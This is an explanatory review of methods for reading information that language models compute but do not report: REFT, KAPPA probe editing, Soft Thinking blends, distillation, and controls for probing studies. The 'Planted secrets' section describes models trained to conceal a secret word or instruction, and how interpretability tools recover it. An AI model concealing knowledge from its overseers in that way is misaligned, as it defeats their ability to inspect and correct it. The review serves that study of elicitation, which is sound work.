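Branching may be more useful for training a model than for answering questions. In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, a model writes a group of replies to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The model learns nothing from a group whose replies are all wrong. If nearly all the replies begin the same way, the group may miss solutions the model could have found from another opening.

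Kim and No, who had found that a reply's first token says little about whether it will be right, changed only how the replies begin. Their method, REFT, picks four of the model's top 20 first tokens at random and divides the group equally among them. The total number of replies and the rest of the training stay the same. The average scores on four sets of harder mathematics problems were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with REFT |
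|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.3% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.5% | 40.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.2% | 57.6% | 63.2% |

These averages give small tests a lot of weight. Two of the four tests contain 30 problems each, and a third contains 40. For Qwen2.5 7B, REFT's 6.2-point gain comes almost entirely from solving eight more problems across those three tests. On the fourth, which has 500 problems, the gain was 1.6 points. Kim and No report that the gains persisted when they repeated the core comparisons with three random seeds. REFT also improved all 12 of their coding results.

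Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain, since generating the replies took about as long as in ordinary training. The researchers also tested whether REFT works only because it stops training from reinforcing the most likely openings. For Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, ordinary training reached 84.5%. Excluding the first token from the training signal gave 84.6%, REFT with that exclusion gave 85.8%, and REFT alone gave 86.3%. The gain must therefore come from the replies that follow the unusual openings.

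REFT doesn't use the order of the candidates. It is as likely to select the token in 20th place as the one in first, so the ranking only determines which openings are acceptable. Raising the temperature for the first token alone reached 85.6%, and applying REFT's procedure to the second token reached 85.3%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from varying the early tokens in general.

### Correcting the choice from inside

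Park and colleagues used their two probes, a truth probe for the correct option and a choice probe for the model's choice, to correct the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Their method, KAPPA, edits the hidden state so that the choice probe's scores match the truth probe's. Suppose the choice probe gives “Sydney” 3 and “Canberra” 2, while the truth probe gives them 1 and 2.5. After the edit, the choice probe also gives them 1 and 2.5, which favours “Canberra”.

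Many edits would achieve this, and KAPPA makes the smallest. If h is the hidden state and the columns of T and C are the directions that the truth and choice probes read, the edited state is

h′ = h + C(CᵀC)⁻¹(Tᵀh − Cᵀh),

leaving out the probes' constant terms. The last bracket is the difference between the two sets of scores. Multiplying h′ by Cᵀ gives Tᵀh, as intended, and everything in the state that the choice probe doesn't read stays the same. In practice, KAPPA can also exaggerate the truth probe's preference, and it repeats the edit for each token the model writes.

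Two older methods served as baselines. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) pushes every hidden state in the same direction, whatever the question. DoLa compares the logits at different layers and favours tokens whose scores rise towards the final layers. The KAPPA column gives the best result from three versions, which edit one, three or six layers.

| Test and model | Unedited | CAA | DoLa | KAPPA | Truth probe's own answer |
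|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 62.3% | 55.6% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.1% | 58.5% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| BBQ age, Qwen2.5 7B | 83.2% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 32.9% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 47.7% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 50.3% |

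KAPPA beats both baselines in every row without adding any written reasoning. It must use more than confidence, because it changes which option ranks first. The gain comes from information in the hidden states and what the probes learned from labelled questions. Those labels matter for the comparison because the unedited model had none. Fine-tuning the model on the same labels would be a more demanding baseline than DoLa, which doesn't learn from them.

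For multiple-choice questions, reading the truth probe's answer is simpler and usually more accurate than editing the model. On TruthfulQA, editing with KAPPA achieved 16.8 of the 19.6 points available from Llama's truth probe, but only 5.3 of the 21.3 available from Qwen's. Editing would be more valuable if it improved ordinary replies, which a four-option probe can't write. When Park and colleagues removed the options and let Qwen answer freely, KAPPA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%, left accuracy on the BBQ age questions almost unchanged, and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%.

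Other internal corrections have lost much of their advantage on newer models. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) re-tested several of them, though not KAPPA. DoLa originally raised early Llama models' TruthfulQA scores by 12 to 17 points. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the best of seven DoLa settings scored one point below greedy decoding. Inference-time intervention, which shifts hidden states in directions found by probes, scored two points below. These tests used 200 and 100 questions, too few to rule out a gain of several points, and Sun reimplemented DoLa instead of using the original code.

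A small trained add-on that adjusts the output scores scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding across all 817 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +1.1. An earlier version had gained 7.5 points, but 27% of the test questions overlapped with its training data. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not be the whole reason for the gap. Asking the model to reason step by step gained 12 points on 200 questions, more than any internal correction in the study.

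Sun also found that the choice of grader can determine whether a method seems to work. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points when graded by a Llama model and fell by 3.9 when GPT-6 Astra graded the same answers. Multiple-choice results such as KAPPA's avoid this problem because they don't need a model to grade them.

### Feeding back a blend of candidates

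Instead of feeding back only the chosen token's vector, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, fed back a weighted average:

e = Σ P(w) e(w),

where e(w) is the input vector for token w and P(w) is its probability. For the question about Australia's capital, the blend would be 69.6% “Canberra”, 25.6% “Sydney” and a little of the rest. In practice, the method keeps only the top 5 to 30 tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model reasons with these blends and then writes its final answer in ordinary tokens. The hope is that it can follow several lines of reasoning at once.

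On four mathematics and science tests, the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose from 83.8% to 86.3%. Two other models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. The correct replies were also 12% to 22% shorter. About two thirds of QwQ-32B's gain came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where its score rose from 76.9% to 83.3%, equivalent to solving two more problems.

The method also includes a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for many steps in a row. Without it, the model tends to fall into repetition, probably because it never saw blends in training. The rule had a large effect on QwQ's results:

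| Method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Blends without the stopping rule | 73.3% | 57.0% |
| Blends with the stopping rule | 83.3% | 62.7% |

Feeding blends of candidate tokens back into the model did worse than ordinary sampling until the researchers added a stopping rule. They reported results for the best combination of stopping thresholds they tried, while the baselines had no such rule. The published gain could therefore come from the alternative tokens, from stopping at a good moment, or from both. Separating these effects would require giving the same rule, tuned in the same way, to a model that feeds back ordinary tokens.

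In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested blends on eight benchmarks, using two of the same models among others. They used Zhang and colleagues' released software, but their description of the procedure leaves out the confidence rule. The averages below are calculated from their eight individual scores, because three of their printed averages don't match those scores.

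| Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Blend | Blend with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 84.6% |

Plain blends did worse than sampling for all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues compared QwQ's predictions after a blend with its predictions after each of the blend's top two tokens alone. The prediction after the blend was usually almost identical to the one after the top token and very different from the one after the second, so the second token had little effect even though it was in the input. In another test, they mixed two tokens in proportions of 60% and 40% and used the logit lens to track the mixture through the model's layers. Traces of both tokens' continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, but the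 stronger token's continuation dominated after that.

Because the top token nearly always wins, reasoning with plain blends resembles greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues restored some randomness by adding noise before forming the blend:

P′(w) ∝ exp((log P(w) + g(w)) / τ),

where g(w) is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature, which they set to 0.5. With this kind of noise, the probability that a token gets the largest share of the blend is exactly its original probability. The method therefore works like ordinary sampling, except that some of the other candidates remain in the mixture. Its lead over sampling, 1.1 to 1.6 points, is the better estimate of what those candidates contribute. Even that may be too high, because the researchers chose the temperature after trying several, and their printed averages imply leads of only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

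The proportions in a blend of tokens matter. When Zhang and colleagues gave the top five tokens equal weight, QwQ solved only 6.7% of the AIME problems. But this may be because equal weights give the first choice too little influence. A better test would keep the first token's weight and shuffle the weights of the others. If accuracy stayed the same, it would depend on the model's confidence in its first choice and not on the order of the alternatives.

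Two other approaches may use blends better. *Mixture of Inputs* (2025) samples a token and then mixes it with the distribution it came from, so the sampled token gets extra weight. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models on noisy blends. It notes that models can't interpret every mixture of token vectors equally well, and suggests that this may be why their reasoning sometimes collapses.

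### Teaching another model with the full distribution

The best evidence that the alternatives themselves are useful comes from a different setting, in which one model teaches another. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities instead of just the right answers. Its training loss for each example is

L = −Σ P(w) log Q(w),

where P is the teacher's distribution and Q is the student's. Training changes the student's logit for each candidate in proportion to P(w) − Q(w). If the teacher gives “Sydney” 25.6% and the student gives it 5%, training raises the student's score for “Sydney”. Training on the label “Canberra” alone would lower it.

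*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) popularised the method. In its best-known experiment, on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. The researchers raised the temperature to 20 because the large network's probabilities for wrong digits were otherwise too small to have much effect. At that temperature, a candidate that had been a million times less probable than another becomes half as probable.

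They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, although the teacher had been trained on 3s. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 images of 3s in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because its baseline score for "3" was too low, and after they raised that score, it recognised 996, or 98.6%. They chose the correction using the test set, so the second figure slightly overstates the student's accuracy. The student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. An 8 that looks somewhat like a 3 gets a higher probability for "3" than one that doesn't. The teacher's confidence in its first choice couldn't have provided this information, because it doesn't indicate which other digit an image resembles.

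In ordinary distillation, where the student sees the teacher's probability for every class, the teacher's confidence might still explain much of the benefit. An example on which the teacher is unsure has less influence on the student, and targets below 100% can stop the student from becoming overconfident. To control for this, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, kept the teacher's probability for its first choice on each image and randomly shuffled the probabilities of the other classes. If the teacher gave a photograph 70% for "wolf", 20% for "fox" and 0.1% for "bus", the shuffled version might give 20% to "bus". Shuffling preserves the teacher's confidence and the set of probabilities but removes the information about which alternatives are plausible.

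The students had the same design as their teachers and learned to sort photographs into 100 classes. Students trained on the original probabilities had error rates about one percentage point lower than their teachers', while those trained on the shuffled probabilities had rates about 0.4 points lower. By this estimate, somewhat more than half of the gain came from which alternatives received which probabilities. The rest remained after shuffling, so it must come from confidence or from the general effect of softer targets. A third group of students learned from labels alone, with each image weighted by the teacher's confidence, and their results were mixed.

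With language models, storing the teacher's probabilities for a hundred thousand tokens at every position takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only the top k. This discards the low ranks and distorts the probabilities that remain. If the student is trained on only “Canberra” and “Sydney” from the earlier example, rescaled to add up to 100%, their probabilities rise from 69.6% and 25.6% to 73.1% and 26.9%, and the student is taught to give every other token zero probability.

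In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) found that training students on only the teacher's top k probabilities made them less capable and less well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. When the researchers instead stored a small random sample of tokens, drawn so that the samples average out to the teacher's full distribution, students with 300 million to 3 billion parameters performed about as well as those trained on all the probabilities. A student therefore doesn't need the whole ranking at every position. Much of the damage from keeping only the top k comes from assigning zero probability to the remaining candidates at every step.

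## Which controls separate real information from an artefact of the test?

Evidence of unreported information often has another explanation. A probe can beat the model's own answer because it was trained on thousands of labelled questions, and a lens can show “Canberra” just because the question asks for a city. A sound test counts only what the scores or hidden states add to what a reader can already get from the model's reply.

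### A test in six steps

The following procedure works for any open model and any large set of questions with known answers.

1. Put the questions to the model with greedy decoding, store each reply and grade it. Keep the wording of the questions fixed from then on.
2. Ask the model how confident it is in each reply, and store that too.
3. Choose what to read: the top two logits, the top-k, all the logits or a hidden state.
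4. Split the questions into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with all rewordings of a question in the same set.
5. On the training set, fit three predictors of the correct answer. The first sees only the reported answer, the second also sees the stated confidence, and the third also sees the chosen scores or states.
6. On the test set, work out each predictor's average loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The second predictor's loss minus the third's estimates the unreported information.

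In the invented example with four options, the model was right on 60% of the questions, and its second choice was right after 55% of its errors. Suppose it states high confidence on half of the questions, where it is right 80% of the time, and low confidence on the rest, where it is right 40% of the time. The best possible predictors would then score:

| What the predictor sees | Average loss (bits) | Improvement (bits) |
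|---|---|---|
| Reported answer | 1.60 | – |
| Reported answer and stated confidence | 1.48 | 0.12 |
| The same, plus the ranking of the four options | 1.41 | 0.07 |

Only the last 0.07 bits count as unreported. Subtracting the last loss from the first, instead of from the second, would attribute 0.19 bits to the ranking, almost three times as much. If the claim is about lower-ranked candidates, the second predictor should also receive the top candidate's probability, because the model's stated confidence may reflect that probability poorly.

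The predictors need a separate test set because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, enough for a predictor to memorise its training questions. If the third predictor's loss were 0.9 bits on those questions and 1.5 on new ones, it would have found nothing that carries over. The test set must also be large. In this example, a 95% interval around the 0.07 bits would be about ±0.03 with 1,000 test questions and ±0.09 with 100, so the smaller test could easily miss the effect.

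The validation set is for choices such as which layer to read. Suppose probes at 32 layers give random yes-or-no answers to 200 test questions. If their errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 57% by luck. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) omits an older result because it came from the layer with the highest test accuracy.

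Comparisons between levels should also use the same number of inputs. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow the "Yes" and "No" scores through all the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, and a probe of these scores identified an object's colour 62% of the time. A probe of an equally long list of final logits identified it 85% of the time. Comparing the layer scores with only the final "Yes" and "No" logits, which gave 14%, would wrongly suggest that the colour information is available only in the middle layers.

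### Missing from the scores, or just not chosen?

A probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, even if the last step of the computation did not lose the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which a model chooses between A and B, each of which is right half the time. The logit of A is always 0, and the logit of B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, but B's logit always indicates which answer is right. A probe of either the hidden state or the two logits could therefore correct every error.

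Always answering "B" would also correct every error, because the errors are exactly the questions where B is right. Results on errors alone therefore need their own baseline, which uses the model's answer and the fact that it was wrong.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also ran an experiment close to the six-step test. Each prompt paired six items with one-word tasks, added distracting words and then asked for the task of one item. They trained one decoder on the last hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 possible tasks, with different prompt wordings for training, validation and testing. On 193 errors made by the fully trained version of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, they found no detectable difference between the two decoders' losses. The state decoder's loss was 0.007 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.162 lower to 0.179 higher.

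That result is only weak evidence that the logits preserve everything. The state decoder was right on 14.0% of the errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%, while guessing randomly among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time. Neither decoder had learned much from about 20 training examples per task. On a copy of the model from early in training, the state decoder's loss was 1.8 higher than the logit decoder's. The state can't contain less information than logits computed from it, so this gap must come from the decoder.

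In the final version, the model ranked the right task second in 43 of these 193 errors, or 22%. If its wrong answer was usually one of the six tasks in the prompt, a random pick among the other five would have been right about 20% of the time.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the hidden states or the probe's own learning. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label.

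| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network does nearly as well on random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column selectivity and recommend probes with high selectivity.

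The control has to be adapted for questions and answers. If every question gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, so even a very flexible probe will score at chance on the control. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in the test set, such as the question's topic or a candidate's name. If a probe does well when all questions about rivers share one random label, it can identify questions about rivers, and its accuracy on the real labels may depend on having learned that the model usually answers those questions correctly.

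*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control hardly resembles real language. “Love” can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same label everywhere, so the best possible probe for the control only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. The score on random labels therefore depends partly on the hidden states, not just on the probe. A low score on random labels is still reassuring, but selectivity is a poor basis for comparing two models.

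### Why a limited reader can gain from processing

In Shannon's information theory, processing can't add information. If t is any calculation performed on X, then

I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Shannon information is awkward for studying language models because it assumes a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power. A factual question determines its own answer, so such a reader needs only the question. Once the question is part of the baseline, no hidden state adds Shannon information about the answer.

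Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with one who must choose a predictor from a fixed set V, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty left for this reader is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X).

In Shannon's sense, an intercepted message in code contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded message does, because unlimited computation could break the code. But a reader who can't break the code learns a great deal when someone else decodes the message.

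The same thing happens with a linear probe and two coins. Let Y be 1 if the coins show different faces and 0 if they match. A linear probe given the two faces can't predict Y better than chance, so it has 0 bits of usable information about Y. If an earlier layer compares the coins and stores the result, the same probe predicts Y correctly every time and has 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

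*Conditional probing* extends the definition to information beyond a baseline B:

I_V(L → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, L).

This means training two probes, one on the baseline B and a row of zeros, and the other on B and the hidden state L. When B consists of the reported answer and the stated confidence, the six-step test estimates the difference between the two probes' losses on new questions.

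Conditional probing gives the baseline, B, to both probes. A simpler method trains one probe on L alone and another on B alone, then subtracts one result from the other. If L has lost information that B contains, this subtraction understates what L adds. For parts of speech in ELMo's second layer, the simpler method gave 0.16 bits beyond the word itself, and conditional probing gave 0.20.

Usable information can also fall from one layer to the next. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured it with the logit lens while models answered questions about a given passage. In Llama models, it was generally higher in some middle layers than in the last layer. A drop in this measure could mean only that the lens works better on some layers than on others, but other results point to a real loss. Llama 2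 7B was right on 54.3% of the questions when it answered normally and on 70.8% when it answered from its best earlier layer. When the researchers amplified the hidden state at a layer chosen using separate questions, accuracy rose to 75.0%.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher changes the hidden state along the direction a probe uses to detect that information, then checks whether the answer changes. The control is a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

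*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into separate features, to compare the features that a probe relies on with those that affect the model's choice between “True” and “False”. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's answers much more often than removing either the same number of random features or the features that mattered only to the probe. Part of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from features that hardly affect the answer.

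Information can also become readable from a model's internal states before it appears in the model's output scores. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight stages of training, on four kinds of controlled task. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, linear probes on the internal states scored the positive case higher in at least 98% of pairs with one positive and one negative case. The models' own output scores took far longer to separate the cases. For the largest model, the share of pairs in which the output scores ranked the positive case higher rose from 52% to 91%, and passed 90% only at the last stage.

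Xun then pushed the hidden states along the probes' directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this had no more effect than random pushes. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons, about two would cross the study's threshold by chance. The information was readable from the start of training, but no reliable causal effect appeared at any stage. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models had similar results.

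The size of the push may explain part of this result. Xun's standard push had a length of 1 at every stage, but in the largest model, the typical size of the state along the probe's direction grew from 0.04 to 2.16 during training. The push was therefore about 26 times that size at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that other strengths had no effect either.

Ravulapalli and Chadha got a very different result from Xun's with pushes half as long as the hidden state. In the final Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, pushing towards the task that a probe had decoded corrected 174 of 271 errors, while random pushes corrected 21. The pushes towards the decoded task raised accuracy over all 400 test prompts from 32% to 75%. The two studies also used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that a failed push is weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

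Their results from step 8,000 include two further checks. The first is overall accuracy, which fell from 25.5% to 23.8% when they pushed the model towards the probe's choice. The pushes corrected 56 of 298 errors but also made some right answers wrong, which a count of corrected errors alone would not have shown. The second check was to push towards the true answer instead, which corrected 239 of the errors. The model therefore already responded to the push at that stage, and much of the failure came from the probe picking the wrong answer.

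### Planted secrets

A test can also miss information that is present. To find out how often this happens, researchers need models whose unreported information they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. The models gave hints but never said the word, which didn't appear in their training conversations either. The researchers then tried to recover the words from the replies to ten prompts per model:

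| Method | Found from at least one of ten replies | Found per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12.0% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35.0% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

Both internal methods missed many secrets that must have been in the models, since the hints were good enough for another model to guess the word. In the last row, the visible-text baseline revealed more than the hidden states did, so the lens results don't show any information beyond the reply. The researchers also helped the tools by choosing the layer where they had often seen the secret words appear.

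A second study by the team, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), measured what the tools add. A small model guessed a secret (a word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction) from a conversation, with or without the output of a lens or autoencoder. The output helped for most combinations of tool and secret. Output from the original model, which had no secret, either didn't help or misled the guesser, except with some of the encoded instructions, which the original model could already decode. This control rules out the possibility that any list of plausible words would have helped.

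When users asked for the secret word directly, almost no method recovered it. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the word, in which case its hidden states at that moment contain little information about it. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the information is absent at other moments.

Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. The word models learned from only 300 conversations about the secret, and such narrow training can leave artificial traces in the hidden states. The researchers therefore mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. An earlier draft left these out, which made the internal methods look unrealistically effective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that a tool's ability to read a planted behaviour varied substantially with the training method, even when the behaviour was equally strong. *How to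 train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that a planted model keeps its general abilities and that its text and hidden states look natural on ordinary prompts.

Results can also mislead when the tester uses the secret to select the evidence. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped the hidden states of 21 secret-word models into regions, producing a list for each model, and displayed one region from each list. The secret was among the displayed region's top four words for 17 of the models, but choosing which region to display required knowing the secret. An investigator who didn't know it would still have to pick a region from the list.

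Output scores can also contain traces of a secret word, even when training has lowered that word's own rank. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared words' scores across models and looked for those that stood out. For a model with the secret word "smile", it found "selfies" and "photographers".

*Pando* (2026) applies the idea to decisions instead of words. It trains models to follow a known rule, then shows an investigator ten inputs and the model's decisions on them, with or without the output of a tool that reads the model's internals on those same inputs. The investigator then predicts the model's decisions on new inputs. The improvement in these predictions with the tool measures what it adds to the ten inputs and decisions.

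### Checking that the scores are the model's own

All of these controls depend on the researcher reading the model's scores correctly. Ruscio and Thompson misread them in the first version of their study of readable but unchosen answers. Models rescale, or normalise, the last hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix. Common software returns this state already normalised, and their code normalised it again.

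Normalising twice can change which token has the highest logit, because normalisation multiplies each number in the state by its own learned weight. In the example with two-number hidden states, the correct state (2, 1) gave “Canberra” a logit of 12 and “Sydney” 11. If the learned weights are 0.5 and 2, then, ignoring a common scale factor, a second pass turns the state into (1, 2) and the logits become 9 for “Canberra” and 10 for “Sydney”.

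To measure the distortion, Ruscio and Thompson compared their reconstructed first choices with the models' real ones on 50 questions per model. The two agreed in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Checking only the correlation between logits would not have revealed the problem, because the distorted logits still correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the real ones.

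The mistake affected Ruscio and Thompson's conclusions. Reconstructed and real first choices agreed least often for Qwen2.5-3B, and Ruscio and Thompson originally claimed that raising the right token's support almost never changed that model's choice. In the revised version, the same kind of edit put the right token first in 90.7% of failures, though the correction may not explain the whole difference because the prompts and the selection of questions also changed. They withdrew their division of models into those limited by weak right answers and those limited by strong rivals. Comparing reconstructed and real first choices takes a few minutes, and any study that recomputes a model's scores should start with it.

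### Where the test is hard to apply

The six-step test is simplest when every answer is one token. With longer answers, a researcher has to find where the answer starts and score complete candidates. Ruscio and Thompson put three worked examples in each prompt because, without them, base models often began with a word of narration, and the position under study no longer contained the answer. They also required at least 70% of a model's fully correct replies to begin with an accepted first token. The eight main models reached 96% or more.

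Grading errors can look like unreported information. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions and the grader rejects one in twenty of its right answers because of their wording. Then 3% of all questions are wrongly counted as errors, and a probe may well find the right answer in all of them. If it does, and also finds the right answer in a tenth of the real errors (4% of all questions), over 40% of the apparent discoveries are grading mistakes. Such errors are common enough to matter. When Ruscio and Thompson corrected their rule for matching answers, 10 to 16 of each model's 500 replies changed label. For one model, 16 labels changed, and only 69 replies were correct under the new rule.

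Outsiders usually can't access a closed model's hidden states, so they can run only the part of the test that doesn't need them. This is why most published results come from smaller open models.

When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, that text often states the conclusion, so a probe applied at the answer may only be detecting what the text already states. The baseline would have to include the whole reasoning, for example by having a second model read it and predict the correct answer.

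A probe of earlier positions in the reasoning could also score well just by working out where in the text a state comes from, because success rates can differ between positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks for this by shuffling the success and failure labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes using the real labels beat those using shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B.
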